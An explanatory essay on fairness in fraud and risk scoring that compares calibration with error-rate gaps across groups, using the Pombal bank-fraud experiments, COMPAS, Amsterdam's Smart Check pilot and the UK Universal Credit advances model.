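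Most real inputs reveal something about a person's group without fully identifying it. Suppose the office in the normal model doesn't know an applicant's group but does know her district. In group A, 80% of members live in the north and 20% in the south, and in group B the shares are reversed. Within each group, fraud is equally common in both districts. If the groups are equally large, prevalence is 3.4% in the north and 1.6% in the south, so a 20% cut-off requires evidence of 1.98 in the north and 2.37 in the south. The resulting error rates lie between those of an office that knows each person's group and those of an office that has no information about it.

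| What the office knows besides x | FPR, A and B | FNR, A and B |
|---|---|---|
| Group | 2.9% and 0.5% | 46% and 73% |
| District only | 2.1% and 1.2% | 52% and 61% |
| Nothing | 1.6% and 1.6% | 56% and 56% |

Models can pick up clues to a person's group that no one would think of as proxies. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues (2026), in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?*, trained models to find signs of disease in chest X-rays without giving them the patients' sex. Another model could still predict patients' sex from a disease model's internal data with an area under the ROC curve of 0.98, where 1 is perfect.

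Parikh and colleagues also tried to erase group information from the models by making the internal data look the same for both groups as a whole, but this often widened the error gaps. In the Dutch dataset, from which they had removed half of the lower-prevalence group's positive cases, their measure of the error gap rose from 0.05 to 0.31. A model that treats the two groups as having the same mix of cases flags about the same share of each, although one group contains many more true cases.

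Making the data look the same among people with the same outcome worked better, reducing the measure to 0.03 in the Dutch dataset. Unlike deleting a column, this requires knowing people's outcomes and groups during training. It also increased the difference in precision from 27 to 34 percentage points.

### Why ordinary training favours calibration

Most models are trained to minimize average prediction error, without a fairness condition. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018), in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*, prove that such training tends to make scores calibrated by group.

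A score that is miscalibrated by group leaves information unused. In the earlier example of a score calibrated only for applicants overall, those who scored 0.2 had a fraud rate of 30% in group A and 10% in group B. Raising their score to 0.3 in group A and lowering it to 0.1 in group B would reduce the average error. Training will make this change if the model's inputs distinguish the groups and the model is flexible enough to treat them differently.

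Liu and colleagues turn this into a bound. Their *calibration gap* is the average distance between a person's score and the true frequency of the property among people in the same group with the same score. The *excess loss* is the model's average squared error minus that of an ideal score, which uses all the inputs and group membership as well as possible. They prove that

calibration gap ≤ 4 × √(excess loss)

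The excess loss can come from too little training data, too simple a type of model, or missing information about group membership when it helps predict the outcome. When all of these problems are small, the score is close to calibrated by group, even if nobody trained it with that goal.

The same paper gives a lower bound on error gaps, measured by average scores among people with the same outcome. For the ideal score, the gap is at least C × Q, where Q is the average distance between a group's prevalence and the overall prevalence, and C is the share of the variation in outcomes that even the ideal score leaves unexplained. For any other score, this minimum is lower by up to 2 × √(excess loss), so it rises as the model gets closer to the ideal. More data can therefore remove the calibration gap but not the error gap, unless the outcome becomes perfectly predictable.

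Liu and colleagues tested this on census records of 48,842 people, using a standard statistical model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Leaving out sex and race made the scores only slightly less calibrated, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped in each tenth of the score range. As they added training data, a measure of miscalibration by race fell towards zero, but the gap in average scores among people with the same outcome did not.

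The bound is less reassuring for rare properties such as fraud. Suppose two equally large groups, A and B, have ideal scores of 4% and 1%, but a model with no useful evidence gives everyone 2.5%. Every score is off by 1.5 percentage points, and the score for group B is 2.5 times the true risk. Yet the model's excess loss is only 0.015² = 0.000225. At that loss, the bound allows a calibration gap of 6 percentage points, which is higher than the prevalence in either group. A fraud model can therefore have a very small average error and still be poorly calibrated by group, so an office should check each group's calibration directly.

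### Does the pattern show miscalibration?

In *Understanding Unfairness in Fraud Detection through Model and Data Bias Interactions*, Pombal, Cruz and colleagues (2022) found that the two error rates moved in opposite directions in classifiers trained on bank-account applications with an artificial group label. They take this as a sign "that the classifier is uncalibrated for this group".

The normal model shows that this doesn't follow. The table below compares four scores the office might use, with the evidence and true prevalence the same for all four. The last column gives the actual fraud rate among people exactly at the cut-off, which is equal across groups if the score is calibrated by group.

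| Score | FPR, A and B | FNR, A and B | Precision, A and B | Fraud rate at the cut-off, A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated by group | 2.9% and 0.5% | 46% and 73% | 44% and 37% | 20% and 20% |
| Blind, without proxies | 2.3% and 2.3% | 50% and 50% | 48% and 18% | 24% and 7% |
| Takes A's prevalence to be 8% | 6.3% and 0.5% | 32% and 73% | 31% and 37% | 11% and 20% |
| Takes A's prevalence to be 2% | 1.2% and 0.5% | 60% and 73% | 58% and 37% | 34% and 20% |

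The calibrated score produces opposite error gaps. The blind score, which uses only x, produces no error gap when the office flags everyone with x of at least 2. But it is clearly miscalibrated by group, because people at the cut-off are more than three times as likely to be frauds if they are in group A than if they are in the other group. If the groups are equally large, this cut-off corresponds to a fraud probability of 16% for the two groups combined. The stricter 20% cut-off used in the district example would also give equal error rates, with precision of 53% in one group and 22% in the other.

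No adjustment of the blind score could fix this. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves that the same score cannot be calibrated at two different prevalences unless it perfectly separates people who have the property from people who don't. In the paper's example, two thirds of the people who score 2/3 have the property. If the number of people with the property doubles and nothing else changes, four fifths of the people who score 2/3 have it.

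Camp's theorem implies that if a score has a monotone likelihood ratio and is calibrated by group, the group with higher prevalence must have the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate. The blind score has a monotone likelihood ratio, but its error rates are equal across groups even though one group has more fraud. It must therefore be miscalibrated by group.

The pattern can also appear with a miscalibrated score. A score based on a prevalence of 8% in group A overstates that group's risk, and both error gaps are larger than with the calibrated score. The difference in false positive rates grows from 2.4 to 5.8 percentage points, and the difference in false negative rates from 27 to 41. A score based on a prevalence of 2% understates group A's risk, but honest people in group A are still more likely to be flagged than honest people in group B. So a group's higher false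 positive rate doesn't show that the score overstates its risk.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, describe this relation for any score that is calibrated for everyone taken together. They compare the groups in two ways. The *score gaps* are the differences between group A's and group B's average scores among honest people and among frauds. The *calibration gaps* are the differences between the groups' fraud rates at the same score. With suitable weights, they prove that

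score gaps + calibration gaps = mean squared error × D

where D is group A's share of all frauds minus its share of all honest people. With equally large groups, group A has 80% of the frauds and 49% of the honest people, so D is about 0.31. The weights reflect how many people each difference concerns and how evenly they are split between the groups.

When group A has higher scores among both honest people and frauds, both score gaps are positive, and a cut-off usually gives group A a higher false positive rate and a lower false negative rate. For a given accuracy, the identity fixes the total of the score gaps and calibration gaps. That total consists entirely of score gaps if the score is calibrated by group, and entirely of calibration gaps if the score is blind to group and uses no proxies for it. Differences in opposite directions can cancel out. If a score overstates group A's risk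 compared with group B's, the calibration gaps are negative and the score gaps exceed the total.

Pombal and colleagues are also inconsistent on this point. They define a calibrated score as one that reflects a person's likelihood of fraud regardless of group, but elsewhere they treat calibration as equal precision. They also report that the group with more fraud has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate "if group-wise precision is balanced", which means the pattern occurs when scores are calibrated in the second sense. They assigned the group label using only the fraud label and chance, so the evidence was equally good in both groups and the data contained no other clues to group. Withholding the group label was enough to balance the error rates, as it is in the normal model. The most likely explanation for the gaps is that the models given the group label learned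 each group's prevalence correctly.

To find out whether a score is miscalibrated, the office has to compare fraud rates among people from different groups who have the same score. Comparing precision is less reliable. If the score is calculated with a prevalence of 8% for group A, precision is lower in group A than in group B, which Camp's theorem rules out for a calibrated score with a monotone likelihood ratio. But if it is calculated with a prevalence of 5%, precision is 39% in group A and 37% in group B, which does not reveal the miscalibration. With the 5% figure, 16.5% of people in group A who score 20% are frauds, compared with 20% in group B. The office would need more than 900 people with scores close to 20% in each group for that difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but it flags only 73 of every 10,000 applicants in group B.

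## Experiments that change the fraud rate

Real groups usually differ in many ways besides prevalence, so it is hard to tell which difference causes an error gap. Researchers can test the effect of prevalence by changing only the fraud rate. Pombal and colleagues did this in 2022 with real bank data and an invented group.

### One bank, two invented groups

The data consisted of more than 500,000 online applications to open an account at a large European bank. About 1% were fraudulent. In this kind of fraud, someone opens an account under a stolen or made-up identity and quickly uses up its credit line. A false positive denies an honest person an account, while a false negative costs the bank money. The models were trained on the first six months of applications and tested on the last two.

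Pombal and colleagues added a column that assigned each applicant to group A or group B. They filled it at random, setting the odds to control each group's size and fraud rate. Because a random column can be related to fraud by chance, they made ten versions for each condition.

They trained six kinds of model on each version: logistic regression, a single decision tree, a random forest, two kinds of boosted trees (which add up many small decision trees) and a neural network. They tried 50 settings of each and focused on the one that caught the most fraud. They set each model's cut-off so that it flagged 5% of all honest applicants, because banks limit how many honest customers they turn away. The overall FPR was therefore always 5%, and only the FPRs of the individual groups could vary. If two equally large groups have an overall FPR of 5% and one has an FPR of 8%, the other's must be about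 2%.

Each model had two versions, one with the group column and one without. To compare the groups, the researchers divided group A's error rate by group B's. They counted ratios between 0.8 and 1.25 as fair, following a rule of thumb from US employment regulation.

### Group size, prevalence and ease of detection

In one experiment, a biased coin flip decided each applicant's group, so the groups could differ only in size. Group A made up 50%, 90% or 99% of applicants. On average, the two groups had equal error rates. But when one group was very small, the ratio of their error rates varied widely between the ten versions, and a model could be clearly unfair to either group.

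Small numbers of frauds explain much of this variation. If applications arrived evenly over the eight months, the test data contained about 125,000. A group with 1% of the applicants would then have only 12 or 13 frauds. If a model misses half of all frauds on average, chance alone gives that group's FNR a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points, so an auditor learns very little from finding a 20-point gap.

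Next, Pombal and colleagues made fraud two or four times as common in group A as in group B, which gave group A a higher FPR and a lower FNR. With a fourfold difference, every algorithm showed this pattern, although the size of the gaps varied. The researchers had predicted that groups with more fraud would "have higher error rates", but this was true only of the FPR.

Finally, they gave both groups the same size and fraud rate but made fraud harder to detect in group A by adding two more columns that distinguished frauds from honest applications much better in group B. Something similar could happen with real applicants if fraudsters who impersonate older people tend to use fake e-mail addresses. A check for such addresses would then work better among applicants who claim to be older.

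Group A had higher false positive and false negative rates in this experiment, meaning that its honest members were more likely to be flagged and its fraudsters were more likely to be missed. Random forests had been the fairest models in the other experiments, but here they were the least fair and the most erratic. Hiding the group column widened the gap in false positive rates, probably because a model without it can't learn that the two added columns predict fraud poorly in group A.

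### What the direction of the gaps reveals

These results suggest that if one group has the higher FPR and the other has the higher FNR, the groups probably differ in prevalence. If the same group has both, the model probably predicts less well for that group. The distinction is useful because better evidence about a group can improve poor predictions but can't remove a difference in prevalence.

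Pombal and colleagues changed only one cause at a time, but in practice both may be present. The table below uses the normal model to show what can happen when they are. The two groups are equally large, and the score is calibrated by group. The frauds' mean evidence is always 2 in group B, and a lower mean in group A makes fraud harder to detect there.

| Prevalence, A and B | Frauds' mean evidence, A and B | Overall FPR | FPR, A and B | FNR, A and B |
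|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% and 1% | 2 and 2 | 5% | 8.3% and 1.8% | 27% and 54% |
| 4% and 1% | 1.2 and 2 | 5% | 8.6% and 1.5% | 57% and 57% |
| 4% and 1% | 1 and 2 | 5% | 8.5% and 1.6% | 64% and 56% |
| Equal | 1 and 2 | 5% | 4.5% and 5.5% | 76% and 34% |
| Equal | 1 and 2 | 15% | 18% and 12% | 46% and 21% |

The first row has the usual opposite gaps. When group A's mean is 1.2, the FNR gap disappears because the group's weaker evidence cancels the effect of its higher prevalence. At a mean of 1, group A does worse on both rates. An auditor using the diagnostic would blame poor prediction and overlook the difference in prevalence, which causes the entire FPR gap. If prevalence were equal and group A's mean stayed at 1, its FPR would be slightly lower than group B's.

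The diagnostic can also fail when prevalence is equal. At an overall FPR of 5%, group A has the lower FPR and the higher FNR, which would suggest that it has less fraud. As in the earlier examples, few people in group A, honest or not, reach a strict cut-off because the evidence about them is weak. A looser cut-off flags many of them because the evidence is also too weak to clear the honest ones. Pombal and colleagues found FPR and FNR gaps in the same direction at the 5% limit, so the outcome also depends on how the evidence differs between groups.

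The direction of the gaps is therefore evidence of their cause, but not proof. An auditor who has the outcomes can check for both causes directly by comparing the groups' prevalence and the areas under their ROC curves.

### Why hiding the group label worked

When only the fraud rates differed, Pombal and colleagues could balance the error rates either by hiding the group column or by equalising prevalence. Hiding the column worked because they had tied it only to fraud, so the rest of the file contained no proxies for it. The blind score in the normal model worked for the same reason. Equalising prevalence removed the link between the column and fraud, leaving the column random, like the coin flip in the group-size experiment.

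Real groups are rarely like this. An applicant's age, for example, is related to income and employment even among honest people. Parikh and colleagues altered prevalence for real groups in five standard datasets. They made versions with natural prevalence, equal prevalence, and with half or three quarters of the positive cases removed from the lower-prevalence group. None of their models received group membership as an input.

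In the COMPAS data, equalising prevalence barely reduced the gap in error rates. A measure combining the differences in the FPR and the true positive rate was 0.14 at equal prevalence and 0.15 after half of the lower-prevalence group's cases were removed. At equal prevalence, the difference in flag rates was also 0.14. That difference is a weighted average of the differences in the FPR and the true positive rate, so one group must have had both the higher FPR and the lower FNR. A likely reason is that inputs such as earlier offences differ between the groups even among people who do not reoffend.

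Withholding group membership can also remove information about risk that the other inputs don't supply. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) reconstructed a lender's risk score without race or gender and found that the reconstructed score tended to underestimate how often Black borrowers would default.

### Real age groups in synthetic data

Banks rarely publish fraud data, so most researchers could not repeat these experiments. Jesus, Pombal and colleagues released a public substitute, the Bank Account Fraud datasets, with *Turning the Tables* (2022). They added noise to real applications, trained a generative model on the noisy data, and used it to create six datasets of one million artificial applications each. The groups are based on age (over 50 or not), which keeps much of its natural relation to the other 29 or so facts in each application.

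In the base dataset, fraud is twice as common among older applicants. Jesus and colleagues suggest that fraudsters prefer to impersonate older people because banks give them larger credit lines. The fraudsters counted in the older group may therefore not be old, but honest older applicants still face the extra suspicion.

| Dataset | Share of applicants in each group | Fraud rate in each group | Other change |
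|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 77% and 23% | 0.9% and 1.8% | none |
| Variant I | 90% and 10% | 1.1% and 1.1% | none |
| Variant II | 50% and 50% | 0.4% and 1.9% | none |
| Variant III | 50% and 50% | 1.1% and 1.1% | fraud easier to detect in one group |
| Variant IV | 50% and 50% | 0.3% and 1.7% in training, 1.5% and 1.5% in testing | none |
| Variant V | 50% and 50% | 1.1% and 1.1% | fraud easier to detect in one group, in training only |

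Jesus and colleagues trained 100 LightGBM models, a type of boosted tree model, on each dataset. They again set the overall FPR at 5%, then divided the lower group FPR by the higher one, so a ratio of 1 means the groups have equal FPRs. For the best models on the base dataset, the ratio was about 0.3, meaning that honest older applicants were flagged at more than three times the rate of honest younger ones.

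Many models were fairer under Variant I, where prevalence is equal, but the results also varied more. The researchers were surprised that the FPR ratios under Variant II were much the same as in the base dataset, even though its fraud rates differ by a factor of about five. In the normal model with equally good evidence, the ratio would have fallen from 0.50 to 0.18. Evidently, the difference in prevalence doesn't predict the size of the gap well when the groups differ in other ways.

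The ratios under Variant III were also similar to those in the base dataset, although the groups there have equal fraud rates and differ in how easy fraud is to detect. A reader therefore can't tell from an FPR gap alone whether it comes from different fraud rates or from differences in how easy fraud is to detect. Jesus and colleagues did not compare FNRs, so their results don't show whether the FPR and FNR gaps ran in opposite directions.

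*Fair for a few* (Yalcin, Ozturk and colleagues, 2025) used the base dataset but drew the age boundary so that older applicants made up only 4% of the training data. The fraud rate was 3.5% among older applicants and 1.0% among younger ones. Logistic regression flagged older applicants 53 times as often as younger ones, though it flagged so few people that it caught almost no fraud. When the researchers resampled the data so that half of the applications in each age group were fraudulent, four standard models flagged older applicants only 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as younger ones.

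These are flag rates, not error rates, and it is unclear which test data produced them. Yalcin and colleagues say they left the test data unchanged, with about 1% fraud. At the accuracy they report for logistic regression, precision on such data would be about 3%, but they report 76%. They probably tested these models on balanced data too. If so, older applicants were still flagged somewhat more often after prevalence was equalised.

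### Simulations and X-rays in 2026

A simulation can show whether small differences in prevalence matter. In *Reweighting is not Harmless*, Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) ran one 3,000 times, drawing 10,000 cases for each condition. Three inputs, all unrelated to group, determined a person's risk. Prevalence was always 10% in group B and was 7%, 10% or 13.5% in group A. The models received the group label, and the cut-off was one half.

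Ionescu and colleagues report flag rates and FNRs for a logistic regression, from which it is possible to calculate the FPRs.

| Prevalence | FPR | FNR |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 1.8% | 57% |
| 10% | 2.9% | 41% |
| 13.5% | 3.8% | 31% |

The FNR and FPR move in opposite directions even though prevalence differs much less here than in the bank experiments. A change of three or four percentage points in prevalence moves the FNR by 10 to 16 points but the FPR by only about one point. An auditor with a small sample would be far more likely to notice the FNR gap.

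The results also depended on the algorithm. When group A had more positive cases and made up a fifth of the population, a decision tree had an FNR gap of only 0.3 percentage points. Decision trees split the data on one input at a time and may never use the group label, in which case they behave like a group-blind model.

In *Synthetic Data Augmentation for Fairness under Data Imbalance*, Ma, Zhang and Zhang (2026) kept prevalence in group A at 50% and lowered it in group B from 50% to 1%. They did not give their models the group label, but the inputs were distributed differently in the two groups. The gap in the true positive rate first grew and then shrank. It shrank because the model missed many positive cases in both groups when prevalence in group B was very low, so the smaller gap was not an improvement.

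Their results also qualify what Pombal and colleagues found about group size. As Ma and colleagues reduced group B from 3,000 training cases to 60, keeping the total at 6,000 and prevalence at 50% in both groups, the gap in the true positive rate generally grew. A single rule fitted to everyone mostly reflects the larger group. This harms the smaller group if the inputs work differently there, but not if they work the same way in both groups, as they did in the bank experiment.

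For their chest X-ray models, Parikh and colleagues removed half of the women's positive cases of two conditions, fluid in the lungs and an enlarged heart. The error gaps between women and men were 0.10 and 0.09. Making the models' internal data look alike for both sexes reduced both gaps to 0.05. The same method had widened the gap in the Dutch census data, so its effect depends on the dataset.

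Parikh and colleagues also trained models on data with equal prevalence across groups and tested them on data with increasingly unequal prevalence. For models trained to treat people with the same outcome alike across groups, the error gap stayed small, moving from 0.05 to 0.03. Prevalence is not part of either error rate, so removing some positive cases at random changes neither rate for a fixed model. Prevalence affects error gaps through what a model learns about it, or through later changes to the model or its cut-off.

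### Language models as risk scorers

An office can also describe an applicant in words and ask a language model how likely fraud is. If the model has not been trained on the office's own cases, it cannot learn the local fraud rates. A change in one group's fraud rate would therefore leave that group's error rates unchanged, as long as the prompt and the cut-off stayed the same. Any gap between the groups' error rates would come from the other facts about the applicants or from what the model already associates with each group.

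Cruz, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2024), in *Evaluating language models as risk scores*, tested 17 language models on five prediction tasks from US census data. The models ranked people well, but their probabilities were poorly calibrated. Models tuned to follow instructions were overconfident when they answered multiple-choice questions, and their calibration improved considerably when the researchers asked for a numerical probability instead. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found across 31 datasets that a model's scores for a task were often consistently too high or consistently too low. An office that sets its cut-off by probability would flag far too many people or far too few.

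Fraud is a harder task. In *Understanding Structured Financial Data with LLMs* (2025), language models performed poorly when they received only the transaction to be judged. Adding similar past transactions to the prompt raised their scores from around 0 to between 0.22 and 0.60, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction. One model, Gemma-3, often based its answer on the share of frauds among those examples. If the examples come mostly from the applicant's own group, that group's fraud rate could influence such a model's answer even if the prompt doesn't mention the group.

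*LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared a language model given no examples with an ordinary classifier on three datasets. The difference in true positive rate between men and women was larger for the language model on income data (0.18 against 0.10) and credit data (0.19 against 0.01), but smaller on COMPAS data (0.15 against 0.22). These are absolute differences on fixed datasets, so they don't show how the gaps respond to prevalence. To test that, researchers could repeat the experiment of Pombal and colleagues with a language model, separately varying the fraud rates in the examples it receives and among the applicants it judges.

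## Audits of deployed systems

Pombal and colleagues changed the fraud rates of invented groups. An auditor can't do that with real groups, and she can calculate only the error rates that the operator's recorded and released counts allow. A confusion table has four cells, so three independent rates are enough to reconstruct it as shares of the group. Precision and the false discovery rate count as one rate because they add up to 1. Auditors have the full table for COMPAS and can rebuild one for Amsterdam's welfare model, Smart Check. For the British model that screens requests for benefit advances, they have only ratios between groups.

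### COMPAS

COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on their predicted risk of reoffending. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of people arrested in Broward County, Florida, with their criminal records over the next two years. Counting a score of 5 or more as a prediction of reoffending, it found a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants.

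| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Precision | 63% | 59% |
| False omission rate | 35% | 29% |

ProPublica concluded from the two error rates that the COMPAS score was biased against Black defendants. Northpointe, the company that made COMPAS, replied that precision was the relevant measure and that a flag was about equally reliable for both groups. The flag was slightly more reliable for Black defendants. Both sides used the same confusion tables, and Chouldechova's identity links the error rates to precision.

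Camp's theorem predicts the direction of the gaps, since he found that the grades roughly meet its conditions. Given the two reoffending rates, however, the theorem guarantees only that the false positive rate is at least 1.25 times as high for Black defendants or that the false negative rate is at least 1.3 times as high for white defendants. The actual ratios were larger, at about 1.9 and 1.7. Parikh and colleagues also found that equalising prevalence in the COMPAS data barely reduced the error gaps of their own models, so the difference in reoffending rates is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

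ProPublica released data on each case, so anyone can calculate other rates or move the cut-off. The main limitation is that the data don't include reoffending that the police never recorded.

### Smart Check's error rates

Amsterdam began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which welfare applications its investigators should examine. The model scored each application using 15 facts about the applicant, such as assets and earlier benefits, and flagged those above 0.56 as "investigation-worthy", a category that includes serious mistakes as well as fraud. The city left gender, nationality and age out of the model.

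Lighthouse Reports published four rates for the city's original model. They are enough to calculate the others.

| | Non-Dutch applicants | Dutch applicants | Published or derived |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 53.0% | 34.6% | published |
| False positive share | 17.7% | 13.7% | published |
| False positive rate | 43.9% | 25.9% | published |
| False discovery rate | 33.3% | 39.6% | published |
| Recorded prevalence | 59.7% | 47.0% | derived |
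| False negative rate | 40.8% | 55.6% | derived |
| False omission rate | 51.9% | 40.0% | derived |

The model wrongly flagged 17.68% of all non-Dutch applicants, or 43.88% of those whose applications needed no investigation. Applicants who needed no investigation were therefore 17.68 / 43.88 = 40.3% of the group, so the prevalence was 59.7%. The model flagged 53.04% of the group in total, so it correctly flagged 53.04 − 17.68 = 35.36%. It therefore caught 35.36 / 59.7 = 59% of the non-Dutch applications that needed investigation and missed 41%. The same steps give the Dutch figures.

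As with COMPAS, the group with the higher recorded prevalence has the higher false positive rate and the lower false negative rate, and its flags are correct somewhat more often.

Smart Check was also not very accurate. It classified about 58% of non-Dutch applicants correctly, while flagging all of them would have been correct for 60%. In the normal model used earlier, the evidence averaged 2 among frauds. Smart Check's error rates correspond to an average of only 0.4 for non-Dutch applicants and 0.5 for Dutch ones.

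With evidence this weak, prevalence strongly affects who gets flagged. Suppose the average were 0.45 in both groups and the city had used a calibrated score that took nationality into account. At the same cut-off, the false positive rates would have been about 54% for non-Dutch applicants and 15% for Dutch applicants, and the false negative rates about 29% and 72%. The actual gaps were much smaller, probably because the model's inputs reflected nationality only indirectly.

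### Which applicants do the rates describe?

Lighthouse Reports obtained results for three sets of cases: the training and test data, a "pre-pilot" set of applications from April 2021 to March 2022, and the live pilot of 2023. The organization doesn't specify which set produced the published rates.

The derived prevalence seems to reflect the training and test data, in which more than half of the cases were investigation-worthy. The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that these data came from 3,400 earlier investigations, so caseworkers had already flagged most of the people in them as suspicious. Caseworkers flagged only about 7% of applicants overall, and a city official said that more than half of investigations of applications found no wrongdoing. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates put fraud at around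 3% of applications.

The pre-pilot is a less likely source of the published false positive shares, because investigators re-examined only the applications that the model had flagged, and calculating a false positive rate also requires knowing how many unflagged applications were in order. However, Lighthouse Reports also writes that non-Dutch people in the pre-pilot were 30% more likely to be wrongly selected, and the published shares have almost exactly that ratio.

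If the rates do come from the training and test data, they are a poor guide to how often the model would wrongly flag an ordinary applicant. Honest people whom a caseworker already suspected probably look more like fraudsters than other honest people do, so the false positive rates in daily use could have been well below 44% and 26%.

The city's chosen measure, the ratio between the groups' false positive shares, also depends on prevalence. It was 1.3 in these data but would have been 1.7 if only 3% of applications in each group had needed investigation and the error rates had stayed the same.

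### Reweighting the training data

The city chose the false positive share because an unjustified investigation can harm applicants. Investigators can demand bank statements, summon applicants to meetings and visit their homes. The city wanted to spread the burden of mistaken investigations evenly. It rejected the false discovery rate because it considered that rate a measure of the model's efficiency rather than of its effect on vulnerable groups.

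The original model did badly by this standard when city staff ran it on the pre-pilot applications in May 2022. Besides the gap between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14% more likely to be wrongly flagged than women. The city then checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few operators do, and found that their mistakes affected women and Dutch nationals more.

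To correct the model, the city changed how much each past case counted in training. It gave more weight to cases involving Western nationals that had warranted investigation and to cases involving non-Western nationals that had turned out to be in order. It gave less weight to the other two kinds.

As an invented example, suppose the training data contain 100 cases from each group, and 60 of the non-Western cases and 47 of the Western ones are investigation-worthy. Overall prevalence is then 53.5%, and the standard method chooses weights that give both groups this prevalence.

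| | Cases | Weight | Weighted total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Western, investigation-worthy | 60 | 0.89 | 53.5 |
| Non-Western, in order | 40 | 1.16 | 46.5 |
| Western, investigation-worthy | 47 | 1.14 | 53.5 |
| Western, in order | 53 | 0.88 | 46.5 |

In the weighted data, nationality no longer predicts whether an application needs investigation, so the model relies less on inputs that were useful mainly as clues to nationality. The city needed to know people's nationality to set the weights, but not to run the finished model.

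After reweighting, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share, and in internal tests the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the gap in false discovery rates grew substantially. Flags had already been more reliable for non-Dutch applicants, and requiring stronger evidence to flag members of a group usually makes those flags even more reliable. The original model had also wrongly flagged parents more often than other applicants, and that gap was wider after reweighting, which the city had not tested for.

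Better prediction can narrow the gaps in false positive rates, false discovery rates and flag rates together. Lighthouse Reports therefore overstates the case when it describes such trade-offs as "mathematically guaranteed" and writes that narrowing the first gap "will invariably" widen one or both of the others. A perfect model would have no gap in false positive or false discovery rates. In the published data, it would flag 59.7% of non-Dutch and 47.0% of Dutch applicants, a difference of 13 percentage points, compared with 18 for the original model. An imperfect model can't close all three gaps while prevalence differs. Reweighting adds no new evidence about anyone, so a trade-off was much harder to avoid.

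### The pilot and its closure

In 2023 Amsterdam piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 new applications. Lighthouse Reports says the pilot ran from June to August, but the city's entry in the Dutch register of government algorithms, *Researchworthiness*, gives the dates as April to July.

The gaps were now reversed. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely than non-Dutch nationals to be. The model also increased the number of investigations, which it was supposed to reduce, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigation.

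The extra investigations happened because the model had learned from data in which more than half of the cases were investigation-worthy, so its scores were too high for ordinary applicants. Lighthouse Reports points out that the city could have fixed this with a higher cut-off. The reversal is harder to explain, because reweighting had balanced the groups in earlier tests. Applicants in 2023 may have differed from those in 2021 and 2022, or staff may have judged them differently. The city acknowledged that deciding what counted as investigation-worthy was partly subjective.

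Chance could also have played a part. Suppose half of the applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men. A rate 22% higher for women would then mean only about 18 more mistakes among 800 women, a difference that chance often produces. If the model wrongly flagged 30% of the men, the same relative difference would be hard to attribute to chance.

The false negative rate in the pilot is particularly uncertain. Applications that the model didn't flag went to ordinary benefits staff, who could still refer them to investigators, so a missed case could be found only if one of the staff noticed something wrong.

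Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, ended the project in late November 2023. The project's manager had wanted about another year to test and refine the model. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte. The Pulitzer Center reports that screening went back to caseworkers, whose mistakes had affected the same groups as the pilot model's mistakes. The register entry, last changed in September 2025, still lists more equal treatment of groups as one of the model's advantages.

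### Universal Credit advances

New claimants of Universal Credit, Britain's main working-age benefit, can ask for a repayable advance while they wait for their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a machine-learning model to estimate how likely a request is to be fraudulent. The model refers high-risk requests to a member of staff, who decides whether to pay without knowing that the model made the referral.

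DWP's July 2025 fairness assessment, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, covers requests made between April 2024 and March 2025. It compares how often the model referred requests from each group, and how often staff then refused payment on those referred requests. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral, so the second measure is precision, assuming that staff decide correctly.

The assessment gives only ratios between groups. Non-UK nationals were referred 2.27 times as often as UK nationals. Precision for non-UK nationals was 0.97 times as high, a difference that was not statistically significant. These two ratios alone imply a large gap in false positive rates.

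Suppose the model refers 100 of every 10,000 requests from UK nationals and staff refuse 50 of them, leaving 50 honest people who were referred by mistake. Of 10,000 requests from non-UK nationals, the model would refer 227. Staff would refuse 48.5% of these, or 110, leaving 117 honest people. The model would then make 2.3 times as many mistaken referrals per request from non-UK nationals as from UK nationals.

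To get false positive rates, we still have to divide by the number of honest requests in each group, but this hardly changes the ratio when fraud is rare. If 5% of requests from UK nationals and 10% of those from non-UK nationals were fraudulent, the ratio would rise from 2.3 to 2.5. If the percentages were reversed, it would fall to 2.2. Chance error in the precision figure also matters little. Even if precision were 10% higher for non-UK nationals, their honest requests would still be referred about twice as often as those from UK nationals.

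Fraud appears to be rare. The department estimates that fraud and error in advances cost between £0 and £60 million in 2024–25, out of £0.8 billion paid, or at most 7.5% by value. The estimate excludes requests that staff refused.

The assessment doesn't give a false negative rate for any group, and we can't derive one from these ratios. In the example, the model catches 110 frauds per 10,000 requests among non-UK nationals and 50 among UK nationals, or 2.2 times as many. If fraud is equally common in both groups, the model is 2.2 times as likely to catch a fraudulent request from a non-UK national as one from a UK national. If fraud is 2.2 times as common among non-UK nationals, the model catches the same share in each group. If it is more common than that, the model misses a larger share of fraud among non-UK nationals, and both error rates are higher for them. The published figures establish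 the gap in false positive rates, but not whether the gap in false negative rates runs in the opposite direction.

### What counts as a good outcome?

The table below applies the same calculation to the other groups in the assessment. The last two columns show how often honest people in each group were referred, relative to honest people in the comparison group, if precision in that group was 10% or 50%. Both columns assume that fraud is rare.

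| Group and comparison group | Referrals | Precision | Honest people referred, at 10% | Honest people referred, at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-UK and UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 2.28 | 2.34 |
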